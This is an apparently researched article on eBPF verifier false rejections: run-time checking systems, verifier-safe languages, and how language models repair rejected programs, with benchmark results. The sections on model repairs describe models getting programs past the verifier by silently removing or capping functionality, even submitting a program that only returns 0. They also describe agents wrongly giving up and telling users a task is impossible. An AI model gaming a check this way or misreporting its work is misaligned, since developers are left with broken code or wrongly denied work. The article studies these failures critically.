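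At first, `bpf_throw` did no cleanup. The verifier was supposed to reject any program that could call it while holding a resource, although it missed some cases involving global functions. *Cleaning up after BPF exceptions* (Alden, 2024) describes patches by Dwivedi that would let the kernel release the resources itself. For each point where an exception can occur, the verifier lists the stack slots that may hold a resource and the type of each. During unwinding, the kernel looks up the list for the current instruction, releases everything on it, and moves on to the calling function. These patches didn't cover spinlocks, so they would not have helped with the counter example.

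Zingerman worried that a new compiler version might arrange the stack differently and put two kinds of resource in the same slot on different paths. The verifier couldn't describe such a slot with a single entry and would reject the program. Zingerman suggested recording resources at run time as the program acquires and releases them. Dwivedi objected that this would add overhead to every program for "a case that will practically never happen in a correct program". In a comment on the article, Dwivedi described a compromise in which the program saves a resource to a dedicated stack slot only if there is a conflict.

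### KFlex: checking the program's own memory

*Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* (Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap, 2024) presents KFlex, which divides safety into two parts. The verifier still checks how a program uses kernel memory and kernel functions, because their rules are too complicated for a simple bounds check to enforce. But the program also gets its own large memory area, called a heap, where it can build lists and trees. There, the kernel only needs to ensure that the program stays inside the heap, which it can do at run time.

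KFlex does so by changing bad addresses instead of stopping the program. Suppose the heap occupies addresses 256 to 511 and the program tries to use address 524. KFlex keeps only the lowest 8 bits, which gives 12, and adds the start of the heap:

(524 mod 256) + 256 = 268.

An address that was already inside the heap doesn't change. Dwivedi and colleagues chose this method because it usually takes a single machine instruction, while detecting the error and stopping would take more. The kernel is safe either way, but a buggy program may overwrite its own data at address 268 and continue with wrong results.

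KFlex can skip a check when the verifier's ranges already show that an access is safe. In tests of 12 operations on four data structures, this removed 79 of 99 checks. The count excludes checks on pointers the program has just loaded from the heap, which KFlex always keeps.

To stop endless loops, KFlex adds a read from a special address to each loop that the verifier can't prove will end. The read normally succeeds and has no effect. If a watchdog finds the program has run too long, it sets the address to zero, so the next read causes a fault. The kernel catches the fault, releases the program's kernel resources using a table the verifier had prepared, and returns a default value. The read adds very little work to each pass of the loop, but the watchdog takes seconds to act. Dwivedi and colleagues suggested reading a clock inside loops as a faster alternative, which is how the timed version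 of `may_goto` now works.

On average, the KFlex versions had 9 percent lower throughput and 31.7 percent higher latency than the same data structures in an unchecked kernel module. KFlex could still make whole applications faster by moving more of their work into the kernel. A KFlex version of Memcached handled 2.3 to 3 times as many requests as ordinary Memcached, and 1.2 to 2.8 times as many as BMC. The advantage over BMC was largest when most requests stored new data, because BMC only speeds up reads.

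But KFlex doesn't help much with false rejections that involve packets, contexts or other kernel memory, because the verifier checks that memory as before. KFlex also adds about 10,500 lines of code, not counting tests, to what the kernel's users have to trust.

### Rex: a safe language and a watchdog

Rex does not use the verifier. Programmers write in a restricted form of Rust, and the Rust compiler checks types and memory use before producing machine code. The compiler rejects `unsafe` blocks, which would let the programmer bypass these checks, and functions such as `core::mem::forget`, which could keep a program from releasing a resource.

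Rust does some checks while the program runs. If an array has ten elements and the program tries to access element 12, Rust raises a panic, an error that normally ends the program. In Rex, a panic handler releases the program's kernel resources and returns a default value to the kernel. Rex records each resource when the program acquires it, and the handler uses this record to release them. Jia and colleagues chose this approach, which Dwivedi had rejected for `bpf_throw`. The handler doesn't run cleanup code written by the programmer, because that code could itself panic.

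These records take some time to maintain. Acquiring and releasing a lock took 183 nanoseconds in Rex and 130 in eBPF, partly because Rex also has to record when the program is inside a helper function. An empty program took about 42 nanoseconds in both. The Rex version of BMC was shorter and slightly faster than the original, and the extra checks had no visible effect on its throughput. One reason is that Rex avoids the tail calls that connect the original's seven eBPF programs.

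Rex stops long-running programs with a timer on each processor. When the timer fires, its code interrupts the program and checks how long the program has been running. If the program has exceeded the limit, the code changes the saved instruction address so the program resumes in the panic handler. If the program is inside a helper function, Rex waits until the helper returns, because stopping there could leave the kernel's data half-updated.

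The limit is the same as the kernel's timeout for detecting a stalled processor, 21 seconds by default. The timer fires at the same interval, so a program that starts just after one check can run for almost twice the limit. The timer keeps a server from hanging forever, but it is far too slow for a packet filter. It also can't stop programs that run inside hardware interrupts.

Rex's trusted base includes the Rust compiler, which Jia and colleagues acknowledge is larger than the eBPF verifier. It also includes 2,200 lines of C in the kernel and Rex's 3,500-line kernel library, about 360 lines of which are unsafe Rust. The kernel can't independently check that the machine code it receives is safe, so Rex is meant to catch mistakes by trusted administrators, not attacks.

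In *Slaying the BPF Verifier*, an abstract for an October 2026 Linux conference, Gattani (2026) of Google acknowledges that these run-time protections involved considerable trade-offs in design and performance. Gattani describes a new version of Rex without panics, in which the compiler does the checking in advance. The developers tested it with ghOSt, a process scheduler.

This version could bring back some of the false rejections that Rex was designed to avoid. If panics are impossible, the compiler has to prove that every array index is valid, or the programmer has to write code for the case where it isn't. Jia and colleagues had warned that tools that automatically prove code can't panic would probably bring back the language-verifier gap. The errors would at least come from the compiler and refer to the Rust source, so they would be easier to understand than a log of registers.

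### ePass: checking the checks

ePass, developed by Ryan Huang's group at the University of Michigan, keeps the verifier in charge. When the verifier rejects a program, ePass tries to repair it by inserting a check or changing some instructions, and then submits the result to the verifier again. This can repeat until the program passes or ePass reaches a retry limit. Other changes, such as extra security checks, come after the program has passed, followed by one last verification.

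Xiang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ePass*, show how this works with a loop that calls a helper function 1,000 times:

| Original program | With a counter |
|---|---|
| | `r6 = 0` |
| `r6 = 1000` | `r7 = 1000` |
| `call fun_5` | `call fun_5` |
| `r6 += -1` | `r7 += -1` |
| `if r6 == 0`, leave the loop | `if r7 == 0`, leave the loop |
| | `r6 += 5` |
| | `if r6 > 1000000`, stop the program |
| go back to the call | go back to the call |
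| after the loop, return 2 | after the loop, return 2 |
| | if stopped, return 0 |

The new counter increases by 5 on each pass, so it only reaches 4,995 in this loop and never stops the program. The code that would stop it is an ordinary exit, which the verifier checks like any other. If ePass inserted an exit where the program holds a lock, the verifier would reject the new version, so ePass doesn't need a separate mechanism to catch missing cleanup.

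A later version of this pass sets the limits automatically. It gives every loop a temporary limit and runs the verifier on the program. If the verifier leaves a loop before reaching the limit, ePass removes that loop's counter. It then divides the remaining instruction budget among the other loops. This saves developers from finding the limits by trial and error, as Cilium's developers did, but the budget still restricts how long a loop can run.

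In one test, the counter stopped a program after about 20 milliseconds, as soon as it reached its limit. Huang (2026) reports in *Research Update* that a watchdog had not stopped the same program within 50 milliseconds. This comparison was easy for ePass to win, because watchdogs like those in KFlex and Rex take seconds to act, but the result does show the advantage of a counter when a program has to stop quickly.

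ePass originally ran inside the kernel. After discussions with kernel developers, Huang's group moved nearly all of it to user space. Of its roughly 12,000 lines of code, only 112 remain in the kernel, where they record what the verifier has worked out about each register. A bug in the rest of ePass can't make the kernel accept a program that the verifier would reject. It could still change what a program does, however, because the verifier doesn't compare the new version with the old one. To look for such bugs, the researchers tested ePass on 504 programs written by people and 10,000 generated by a fuzzer, and found no differences in behavior.

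They also collected 23 safe programs that the verifier had rejected:

| System | Programs it got accepted |
|---|---|
| ePass | 21 |
| BCF | 19 |
| KFlex | 2 |

Huang notes that BCF is better at overcoming the limits of the verifier's analysis but can't fix problems the compiler introduces. For example, a proof can't help if the compiled program actually uses a shortened address, but ePass can change the instructions. KFlex's low score is unsurprising because it was built for programs with their own data structures and keeps most of the verifier's other rules.

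The difference between ePass and BCF is only two programs. ePass succeeded on 21 of 23, and even if those programs had been a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 73 to 98 percent. The researchers instead chose them from GitHub, Stack Overflow and projects such as Cilium and Falco, a security monitor (Huang, 2025, *ePass*). They also use rejected programs to decide which repairs to develop next, so ePass may do worse on programs its developers haven't seen. Both failures involved tail calls.

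### How many checks a program would need

Most memory accesses are easy to prove safe, so a program doesn't need to check every one at run time, which could slow a busy packet filter too much. In *SoK*, a 2025 systematic study of eBPF memory safety, Kaiming Huang, Sampson and colleagues analyzed 31 programs from the Linux kernel and 126 from BCC, a popular collection of eBPF tools. They could not prove the safety of 1.62 to 3.74 percent of memory operations, compared with 8.81 percent in ordinary C programs.

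The figure is a range because the analysis has incomplete information about the kernel. The lower end counts only operations that the analysis would classify as unsafe whatever the kernel's data looked like, such as those with a variable length. The upper end also counts operations that might be safe if the analysis had more information, such as the size of a kernel structure. When the researchers supplied some of this information, the upper figure fell to 1.74 percent.

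These percentages correspond to an average of 37 to 85 operations per program, or about 40 with the extra information. If each operation needs one check that runs once and takes half a nanosecond, the checks take about 20 to 43 nanoseconds in total. At a million packets per second on one processor core, that is 2 to 4 percent of the available time. A check inside a loop that runs a thousand times would add 500 nanoseconds. Small packet filters have far fewer memory operations than the average program in this study and may not need any checks.

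The checks also add to the verifier's work, but they don't double the number of paths as ordinary branches do. If a check fails, the program exits immediately, so the verifier has only a few more instructions to follow on that path.

This is a rough estimate, because the researchers used their own analysis tools and not the Linux verifier. Published programs have usually passed the verifier already, so the figures don't show how many checks would be needed to rescue rejected ones. Some of the unproved operations also need more than a bounds check:

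| Possible error in public eBPF programs | In the program's own memory | In memory shared with the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Access outside an object | 33.5% | 48.9% |
| Use of the wrong type | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Use before allocation or after release | 5.8% | 7.2% |

A bounds check could handle the first row, about 82 percent of the total. To catch a use after release, the kernel would have to track which objects still exist. More than half of the unproved operations involve shared memory, which a private heap like KFlex's does not protect.

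ePass reduced the performance of four network programs by less than 2 percent on average, even with a check that tracks whether a program has written to each byte of its stack before reading it. This overhead is consistent with adding a small number of checks. Loading takes longer because the verifier has to examine the program at least twice.

Run-time checks can also catch unsafe programs that the verifier accepts by mistake. *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions* describes a system that stops a program if its actual values leave the ranges the verifier calculated. Huang's group tested ePass against five published attacks on eBPF, and it stopped all of them. These checks have to run even in programs that the verifier considers safe, so they add overhead without reducing false rejections.

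### What a stopped program leaves undone

Releasing locks and sockets protects the kernel, but it doesn't finish the program's work. Suppose a program moves 100 units of network quota from one customer to another. If it subtracts 100 from the first customer's map entry and a check fails before it adds 100 to the second, the units are lost even though the kernel is unharmed.

KFlex explicitly restores only the kernel's state. In one example from Dwivedi and colleagues, a program holds a lock in its own heap while searching a list. The table of what to release at that point is empty, because the lock doesn't belong to the kernel. An application that shares the heap might then wait for a lock that nobody will release. When KFlex cancels an endless loop, it also stops the same program on every other processor, on the assumption that the program has a bug.

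After a panic, Rex unloads the program, deletes the maps it used, and unloads any other programs that share those maps. This keeps other programs from relying on data left half-finished, but a bad index in a minor statistics program could cause Rex to unload a firewall that uses the same map.

A stopped program also has to return a value. By default, KFlex denies the request if the program enforces a security policy, and lets the packet through if the program handles network traffic. Letting packets through is sensible for a program that counts them but dangerous for one that blocks attacks, because an attacker who can trigger the time limit can get past the filter. Users can choose a different value. In the ePass loop example, the program returns 2 when it finishes and 0 when the counter stops it. At the network driver's hook, 2 means that the packet may pass, while 0 signals an error and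 the kernel drops the packet.

Programmers can limit the damage by doing everything that might fail before they change any shared data. The quota program could look up both map entries and check both amounts before doing the subtraction and the addition. But if a tool inserts the checks after compilation, the programmer may not know where the program can stop.

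## How machine-written programs fare against the verifier

ePass writes small parts of eBPF programs, and other software writes whole ones. Compilers for special-purpose languages can avoid rejection by limiting what their users can ask for. Language models will attempt almost any program. The better ones often get past the verifier, but many of the programs they get accepted don't do the job.

### Languages that compile only to acceptable code

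A domain-specific language, or DSL, is a small language for one kind of job. In bpftrace, for example, an administrator describes what to measure in the kernel, and bpftrace generates the eBPF program. Administrators don't need to know much about eBPF unless the verifier rejects the generated program, because the error then refers to registers in code they didn't write.

Solleza, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Extension DSLs Should Be Verifier-Safe!*, argue that compilers should make this impossible. They call a language verifier-safe if every valid program in it compiles to bytecode that the verifier accepts, and they compare four ways to achieve this:

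| Strategy | What the compiler does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier iteration | submits one version after another until one passes | far too many possible versions |
| Verifier modeling | keeps an approximate set of the verifier's rules and submits only promising versions | the approximation can be wrong |
| Verifier extraction | derives the rules mechanically from the verifier's source code | the formulas for the whole verifier take too long to solve |
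| DSL-guided iteration | divides the work between the kernel and user space | slow if too little of it stays in the kernel |

Solleza and colleagues prefer the last strategy, which works because user-space programs don't have to pass the verifier. In the simplest version, the eBPF program only reads some kernel data and sends it to an ordinary application, which does everything else. They call such an eBPF program a minimum verifier-safe function. A DSL has a limited number of basic operations that must run in the kernel, so its developers can write one of these functions for each operation and test them all on a particular kernel in advance. If they all pass, every program in the language has at least one version that will load on that kernel.

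Suppose an engineer looking for slow system calls uses an SQL-like language to request the longest duration of each type of call in every one-second period. The simplest way to run this query uses two eBPF programs, one that runs when a system call starts and one that runs when it ends. Each program sends the process ID, the call number and the current time to an application in user space, which matches the starts with the ends and finds the longest duration. Neither eBPF program contains a loop or calculation that the verifier could fail to analyze.

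But sending every event to user space is slow. Solleza and colleagues ran this query on a server with a busy RocksDB database and measured how much throughput the database lost. They did the same with a second query, which recorded the duration of every call.

| Version | Loss with first query | Loss with second query |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized by hand | 0.8% | 5.0% |
| bpftrace | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Minimum functions only | 72.7% | 72.5% |
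| More operations moved into the kernel | 1.2% | 5.3% |

bpftrace did worse on the second query than the table suggests, because it dropped 95 percent of the events.

The last row shows that a version built from the language's own operations can be almost as fast as one optimized by hand. A compiler could look for such a version by starting with the minimum functions, moving more operations into the kernel, and checking whether the result still passes the verifier. It should keep trying after a rejection, because operations that fail separately may pass together. An array lookup might fail because its index could be any number, but pass when a filter before it limits the index.

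Solleza and colleagues leave the design of this compiler to future work. For the experiment, they wrote the operations themselves and combined them into the programs they expect the compiler to produce. The results therefore show what speed is possible, but they don't show how easily a compiler could find the right combination.

This approach suits measurement better than packet filtering, because a filter can't wait for user space to decide what to do with a packet.

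Some existing languages would have to lose features to become verifier-safe. Syrup, a scheduling language, allows arbitrary pointer operations, so its users can write programs that really are unsafe. Solleza and colleagues would replace the pointers with named fields such as `Packet.udp_header`. That would also rule out some safe programs, but users would learn about the restriction from the language instead of from the verifier.

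### Searching for a faster program

K2, a research system from 2021, takes an eBPF program and searches for a more efficient version. If a search like this optimizes only for speed and correct results, it can easily produce programs that won't load. For example, the verifier accepts the program that counts system calls only if it includes the test `off > 500`, even though the test never changes the program's results. A search for the shortest equivalent program would delete the test, and the verifier would reject the program.

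K2 treats the verifier's rules as constraints on its search. It expresses them as formulas and uses a solver to determine whether a new version of a program should pass. But Linux has no complete written specification of these rules, so K2 has to approximate them. As Solleza and colleagues point out, a program that satisfies K2's constraints can still fail to load, and the developer then has to fix machine-written code.

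The verifier's rules also change between kernels. Formulas describing the 2021 verifier would not include circular ranges or scalar evolution, so K2 might discard a faster program that a current kernel would accept. These mistakes matter less to an optimizer than to a developer with a new program, because the optimizer can always return the original version, which already loads.

### What language models do with a rejection

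Compilers and search programs need someone to write down their rules, while language models learn from large amounts of existing code and text, including material about eBPF. Kgent, a 2024 system, used language models to write eBPF programs. *Kernel Extensions Large Language Model Agent*, a slide deck about Kgent, describes models that chose the wrong helper functions or hooks and wrote programs that the verifier rejected or that passed but behaved incorrectly. Kgent let the model look up relevant material and work in several steps. The slides suggest improving it with tests, counterexamples and better contracts, which are statements of what must be true before and after a piece of code runs.

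Some of the same researchers later studied how well models repair rejected programs. Zheng and colleagues reproduced the 235 rejections and built bpfix, a tool that reads the verifier's log and looks for the point where the verifier could no longer prove something the program needed. For the program that looks for a UDP header after an IPv4 or IPv6 header, bpfix points to where R5 changes from a packet pointer to a number, and suggests using the pointer the program has already checked.

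In another example, from the Aya project, a program tried to increase a number in a map by writing directly to the map's address, and the verifier returned the error "only read from bpf_array is supported". The error is accurate but doesn't show how to write to the map. bpfix adds that the program must first look up an element and then write through the returned pointer, which is how the developer fixed it.

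Zheng and colleagues created 75 repair tasks, called bpfix-bench, to test whether bpfix's diagnoses help language models. They built 40 around a particular fact that the verifier needs and shortened the other 35 from code in open-source projects such as Cilium. Each model received a faulty program with either the verifier's raw log or the diagnosis from bpfix. A repair counted only if it compiled and passed the verifier, functional tests, and further checks that it had preserved the meaning of the source code.

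The table shows where each model's first attempts ended:

| Model and input | Didn't compile | Rejected by the verifier | Failed functional tests | Failed source-semantics checks | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, raw log | 3 | 19 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, diagnosis | 1 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2, raw log | 1 | 10 | 11 | 25 | 28 |
| GLM 5.2, diagnosis | 1 | 5 | 9 | 22 | 38 |
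| Qwen2.5 3B, raw log | 7 | 62 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, diagnosis | 14 | 39 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The row for Qwen2.5 3B with the raw log adds up to only 72 because three logs made the prompt too long for the model. The diagnoses are shorter, and all of them fit in the prompt.

The diagnosis helped all three models on the first attempt. It cut verifier rejections by about half for the two larger models. The tests didn't depend on bpfix, so a model couldn't pass them just by following its advice. But more than half of the tasks were built around the kind of fact that bpfix looks for, so the benefit may be smaller for an ordinary collection of rejected programs.

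Zheng and colleagues also gave the models a second attempt with information about the first failure. Qwen3.6 27B then repaired 30 programs with the raw log and 44 with the diagnosis. GLM 5.2 repaired 52 with one input and 47 with the other. The paper doesn't make clear which is which, but the 52 presumably belongs to the diagnosis, since the paper says it helped every model. Either way, GLM repaired at least 47 programs with two attempts and the raw log, compared with 38 with one attempt and the diagnosis.

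### Accepted but wrong

The two larger models produced more programs that passed the verifier but were wrong than programs that failed to pass it. With the raw log, Qwen3.6 27B got 53 of its 75 programs past the verifier, but 31 of those were wrong. GLM 5.2 got 64 accepted, of which 36 were wrong. Most of the wrong programs also passed the functional tests, and 22 of Qwen's and 25 of GLM's failed only the source-semantics checks.

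Suppose a program copies a packet into a log, and the verifier rejects it because the length has no upper limit. A model could cap the length at 64 bytes. The new version loads and passes a test with a 50-byte packet, but it cuts off the end of every packet longer than 64 bytes. Cilium's developers knowingly made a similar compromise when they limited the number of IPv6 headers. But if a model makes such a change without mentioning it, the user may not find out until they need the missing data.

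The verifier doesn't check whether a program does what it is supposed to do, so an agent (a language model that can run tools and act on the results) could get almost any program accepted by deleting the part that caused the rejection. At the extreme, it could submit a program that just returns 0. A developer who lets an agent work until the program loads therefore needs another way to check that the program still does its job.

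Better diagnoses lowered the share of wrong programs among those that passed the verifier, from 58 to 41 percent for Qwen3.6 27B and from 56 to 45 percent for GLM 5.2. A model given the reason for a rejection has less need to remove code at random, but its fix can still change the program's behavior.

### Results from stronger models

None of the three models in bpfix-bench was among the strongest available in 2026. Dwivedi tested some stronger models while redesigning the verifier's error messages. One reason for the redesign was that unclear errors slow down AI agents, which can otherwise revise a program much faster than a person can.

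The evaluation in *History log of /linux/kernel/bpf/diagnostics.c* tested 15 combinations of model and settings on 20 rejected programs from the kernel's tests. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Dwivedi removed comments that might give away the answer and didn't let the models search the internet or run any code. Each model saw the program with either the old log or the new report and proposed a fix. The answers were graded from 0 to 4, where 3 meant a likely fix with some details missing and 4 meant a fix that a developer could apply.

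| Result | Old log | New report |
|---|---|---|
| Grade of 3 or 4 | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Grade of 4 | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Average time per answer | 44.1 seconds | 37.3 seconds |
| Total cost of the answers | $10.37 | $8.93 |

The models nearly always understood roughly what was wrong, even with the old log. The new report mainly helped them give a complete fix, and they reached it faster and at lower cost. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, improved the most, from 45 to 80 percent complete fixes. Opus 4.8 at its high setting went from 70 to 90 percent, while GPT-5.3 Codex at its high setting fell from 85 to 80. With only 20 programs, one answer changes a model's score by five points, so the drop for GPT-5.3 Codex means little.

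These scores are much higher than those in bpfix-bench, but the two evaluations measured different things. In Dwivedi's, nobody compiled or loaded the fixes. If a model had the right idea but made a mistake in the code, or changed what the program did, it could still get a good grade. The kernel's tests are also short and public, so the models may have seen the originals during training.

Most of the 20 programs are also unsafe, so the verifier was right to reject them. For example, one acquires a resource and never releases it, and another uses a packet pointer after the packet may have moved. Only two of the cases involved the verifier's limits. The results therefore show that strong models can explain correct rejections, but they are much weaker evidence about false ones, where the model has to recognize that the code was correct and find another way to write it.

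### Translating C into Rust with a proof

A more demanding test is to have a model rewrite a whole program and then prove that it still does the same thing. Dasu, Santra and colleagues (2026), in *HEIMDALL*, used this method to translate 115 eBPF programs from C into Rust, using the Aya library. Their system, Heimdall, works in six stages:

1. A language model translates the program.
2. Heimdall compiles it and submits it to the verifier, and the model repairs any errors.
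3. A separate tool rejects Rust code that bypasses Aya's safety features.
4. Heimdall runs both versions of the bytecode with symbols in place of the inputs, which gives formulas for everything the programs might do.
5. A solver called Z3 looks for an input on which the two versions return different values, leave different data in a map or send different output.
6. If it finds one, the model decides whether the translation is wrong or the original C program has a bug.

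Suppose the original C program accepts packets of at least 14 bytes, and the model writes `len > 14` instead of `len >= 14`. The translation would pass the verifier and probably most tests, but the solver would return a length of 14 as a counterexample. Heimdall would then send the counterexample back to the model to correct the translation. If the model flags a bug in the C program instead, Heimdall stops the translation and reports the bug.

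Heimdall proved 109 of the 115 translations, about 95 percent, equivalent to the originals. The proofs don't cover runs that trigger certain errors in the C program, since the Rust version is supposed to behave differently there. For three of the remaining programs, Heimdall could prove only some of the entry points equivalent. The other three were too complex for it to finish the analysis. The verifier comes earlier in the process, so it can't have caused any of these six failures.

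That is a much better record than the models had in bpfix-bench, but translation makes it easier to get past the verifier because the model begins with a program that already loads and Heimdall lets it try repeatedly. The results still show that a language model can satisfy the verifier reliably when it gets enough feedback. Since the solver checks each result, users have to trust Heimdall's symbolic analysis and equivalence checker, but not the model's translation.

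### Bugs that the verifier accepts

Heimdall also found bugs in nine of the original programs, all of which the verifier accepts. Developers have fixed all of them except BMC, an in-kernel cache for Memcached whose project has been inactive since 2021.

| Bug | Programs | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a structure left unset | `bashreadline`, `offcputime` | old stack contents reach user space |
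| Error from a helper function ignored | `bashreadline` | sends an event even if reading the data failed |
| Size too large | `filetop`, `gethostlatency`, `slabratetop` | copies memory past the end of a string |
| Size too small | `biostacks`, `biosnoop` | cuts off command names |
| Return value meant for another hook | BMC | drops packets that should pass |
| `=` instead of `==` | Katran | overwrites a protocol number |

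`bashreadline` reports the commands that people type into a shell. It sends an 84-byte structure with 80 bytes reserved for the command. After a short command such as `ls`, most of those 80 bytes still contain whatever was on the stack before, and Dasu and colleagues found kernel addresses there. Linux loads the kernel at a random address at each boot to make attacks harder, and these leftover addresses revealed the kernel's location. The verifier accepts the program because Linux drops the rule against reading unwritten stack slots for users with CAP_PERFMON.

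`filetop` leaked even more. It reads file names from kernel memory, but always copies 4,096 bytes, the size of its own buffer, however long the name is. The verifier confirms that the buffer is large enough but cannot determine from the bytecode where the name ends, so the program can copy almost 4 KB of unrelated kernel memory along with the name.

BMC's bug is in two programs at the traffic-control hook for outgoing packets, which return 2 when they exit early. That value lets a packet pass at the network driver's hook, but at the traffic-control hook it makes the kernel drop the packet. The verifier accepts any integer there, but Aya has separate types for the two sets of return values, so the Rust compiler can catch the mistake.

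Dasu and colleagues describe four further types of bug that the verifier accepts, and they emphasize that the list isn't complete. In the 115 programs, they also found and corrected 137 places where the code ignored a possible error from a helper function.

People wrote the original programs, so these bugs aren't specific to language models. Meta uses Katran in production, and BMC was the subject of a well-known research paper, but nobody had fixed the bugs. If such bugs can get past the verifier and ordinary use in code that people wrote carefully, they can also do so in model-written code that nobody has read.

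### New programs have nothing to compare against

Heimdall needs an existing program as a reference. If a user asks an agent for a new packet filter, there is no earlier version for a solver to compare it with. The user could write a specification, but this takes much of the effort that the agent was supposed to save. Heimdall also can't check whether the original program does what its author wanted, although it can find some things that would be mistakes in any program.

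Process schedulers are easier in one respect, because people can measure whether a new one improves performance. *Towards Agentic OS* (2025) describes SchedCP, a system in which several agents study a workload, then write and deploy an eBPF scheduler for it. Before deployment, SchedCP analyzes and tests the agents' code, in addition to the checks made by the kernel's verifier. The schedulers improved performance by up to 1.79 times, and the system cost one-thirteenth as much as a simpler way of using agents. So agents can produce useful eBPF programs, although a performance test might not reveal a scheduler that occasionally treats one process unfairly.

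Security patches are harder to judge by results. In *shirudo*, Borkmann and Fastabend (2026) propose using eBPF to block newly discovered security holes on machines that can't restart right away. They see an agent working closely with a human operator as the natural author of such a patch. If the verifier rejects the patch, the operator at least knows the machine is still vulnerable. A patch that loads but misses one form of the attack could be more dangerous, because the operator may think the problem is solved.

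Borkmann and Fastabend decided against a special configuration language for these patches because they believe agents work better directly with code. Solleza and colleagues would give people a restricted language so they never have to deal with the verifier. An agent that writes eBPF code directly can use everything eBPF offers, but it has to deal with every rejection. The better approach probably depends on the job. A language for measuring system calls needs only a few operations, while a security patch may have to attach to almost any part of the kernel.

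### Agents that stop trying

When the verifier rejects a program, an agent may mistake the rejection for a limit of eBPF, give up and do the job another way. Starovoitov described this problem in a talk on May 4 at bpfconf (2026), a workshop for BPF developers. Alden (2026) reported the talk for LWN in *BPF in the agentic era*. Starovoitov called it "more of a scream of realization" than a presentation, but also used it to propose changes to BPF.

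This testimony comes from a few teams, so it can't show how often agents give up or whether newer models do so less. It is still worth taking seriously, because an agent often can't tell from the error message whether the program has a bug, the verifier has failed to recognize safe code, or eBPF can't do the job. An agent may also have learned from old tutorials that eBPF doesn't allow loops, and a rejected loop would then seem to confirm it.

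A developer with years of verifier experience knows that a rejected program may need only an unsigned counter or a bounds check in a different place. An agent without that experience might move the work to user space, where it runs more slowly, or tell the user that it can't be done. Either way, researchers may have no rejected program to find.

Agents do have one advantage over people, since they can retry with little effort. Verification is quick compared with the time a model needs to write an answer, so an agent could try dozens of versions in an hour and spend almost none of it waiting for the verifier. This helps only if the agent keeps trying, and bpfix-bench can't show whether it would, because the benchmark prompted the models for a repair every time and allowed at most two attempts.

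## Should the rules change when machines write the code?

To keep agents from giving up on eBPF, Starovoitov wants to change the verifier so that it hardly ever rejects a correct program. In the May talk that Alden reported, he argued that agents need fast and clear feedback because they write a program, try it and react to the result. In his view, their code is often correct, so the verifier is usually at fault when it rejects that code. He therefore wants kernel developers to remove the limits that cause such rejections and add run-time checks wherever the verifier can't prove safety.

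Under the proposal, the verifier must accept any program that is written in safe Rust (code without `unsafe` blocks), compiles, and calls only the kernel functions that eBPF allows. If the verifier rejected such a program, kernel developers would have to fix the verifier, whereas today programmers have to rewrite correct programs that it rejects.

Taken literally, the rule conflicts with most of the verifier's fixed limits:

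| Current restriction | What safe Rust allows |
|---|---|
| One million instructions processed during verification | any number of branches and nested loops |
| Loops must end in a way the verifier recognizes | `loop {}`, which never ends |
| 512 bytes of stack | large local variables |
| Eight levels of function calls, no recursion | long chains of calls, and recursion |
| Five 8-byte registers for arguments | more arguments, and larger ones |

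The proposal needs run-time checks because if the verifier has to accept the endless loop `loop {}`, something else must stop it. Recursion also needs a check that there is still room on the stack.

### Is the verifier usually at fault?

The answer depends on how often agents write safe code and how often the verifier rejects it. Let s be the share of an agent's programs that are safe, and f the share of those safe programs that the verifier rejects. A sound verifier also rejects every unsafe program, so the share of rejections that are false is

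sf / (sf + 1 − s).

| Programs that are safe (s) | Safe programs rejected (f) | Rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 31% |
| 90% | 20% | 64% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% |
| 99% | 5% | 83% |

Even if nine in ten of an agent's programs are safe, its own mistakes could still cause most of its rejections. Existing studies don't report how often current agents write safe code or what share of their rejections are their own fault. Most of the rejections that Zheng and colleagues reproduced needed a fix in the source code, but that sample is weak evidence about programs written by strong models.

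Starovoitov's premise is more convincing for Rust than for C. The Rust compiler catches many memory errors before verification, so a larger share of the programs that reach the verifier should be safe.

Many wrong repairs in bpfix-bench passed the verifier, which is a reason not to trust an agent's code just because it loads. They are also an argument for Starovoitov's side, because if the verifier accepts a safe first draft, the model doesn't have to rewrite it and risk breaking it.

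Dwivedi's tests of the new error messages showed that faster and clearer feedback helps agents, which is a stronger argument for improving the messages than for rejecting fewer programs. Run-time checks can delay feedback. If an agent forgets to check a packet's length, the verifier currently reports the mistake within seconds, while a run-time check has no effect until a short packet arrives.

### What kernel developers had built by December 2026

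Much of the work so far has gone into features that Rust programmers take for granted. A Rust function that divides two numbers might return a `Result`, which holds either the answer or an error code. With 64-bit numbers, a `Result` takes 16 bytes, half of which record whether it holds an answer or an error. An eBPF function could return only the 8 bytes in R0, so the compiler rejected functions that returned larger structures.

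Linux kernel developer Yonghong Song explained the solution in October. The function returns the first half of the value in R0 and the second in R2, and the verifier rejects any function that leaves R2 unset. Functions can also take 16-byte arguments, which occupy two registers. These structures still can't contain most pointers, but a returned one can contain arena pointers.

Song also presented patches for Rust's panics. As the kernel unwinds the stack, they run each function's own cleanup code, which `bpf_throw` skips.

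Other changes concern the kernel's interfaces. Linux 7.3 lets programs pass arena pointers to kernel functions, according to the list of merged branches in OpenNET's *Changelog in Linux kernel 7.3*. The verifier uses type information called BTF to work out what a program's data structures contain. *EXTENDING BTF TO SUPPORT MORE LANGUAGES* (Maguire and Carvalho de Melo, 2026) reports that the kernel can load BTF for two process schedulers written in Rust.

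Run-time limits have become stricter too. The November test version that Torvalds announced gives each run of a program a single `may_goto` time allowance instead of one per function call, and also ends `bpf_loop` when that time is up. This makes it safer to accept loops that the verifier can't follow to the end.

None of these changes removes the million-instruction budget or amounts to the more fundamental rewrite that Starovoitov called for in October.

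Even with all these features, the Rust rule would be hard to satisfy, because the compiler may delete a bounds check that it can prove unnecessary but the verifier can't. Either the compiler has to keep the check, the verifier has to find the same proof, or the kernel has to put the check back.

### Why strictness may cost a machine less

The same facts about agents can support the opposite conclusion. A person may spend an afternoon rearranging correct code for the verifier, while an agent can try another version almost immediately. At the speed and cost of the answers in Dwivedi's tests, 30 attempts would take 22 minutes and cost about a dollar. Ugly code and redundant checks are also no burden to an agent, and it could run a solver to produce a certificate that few programmers would want to write.

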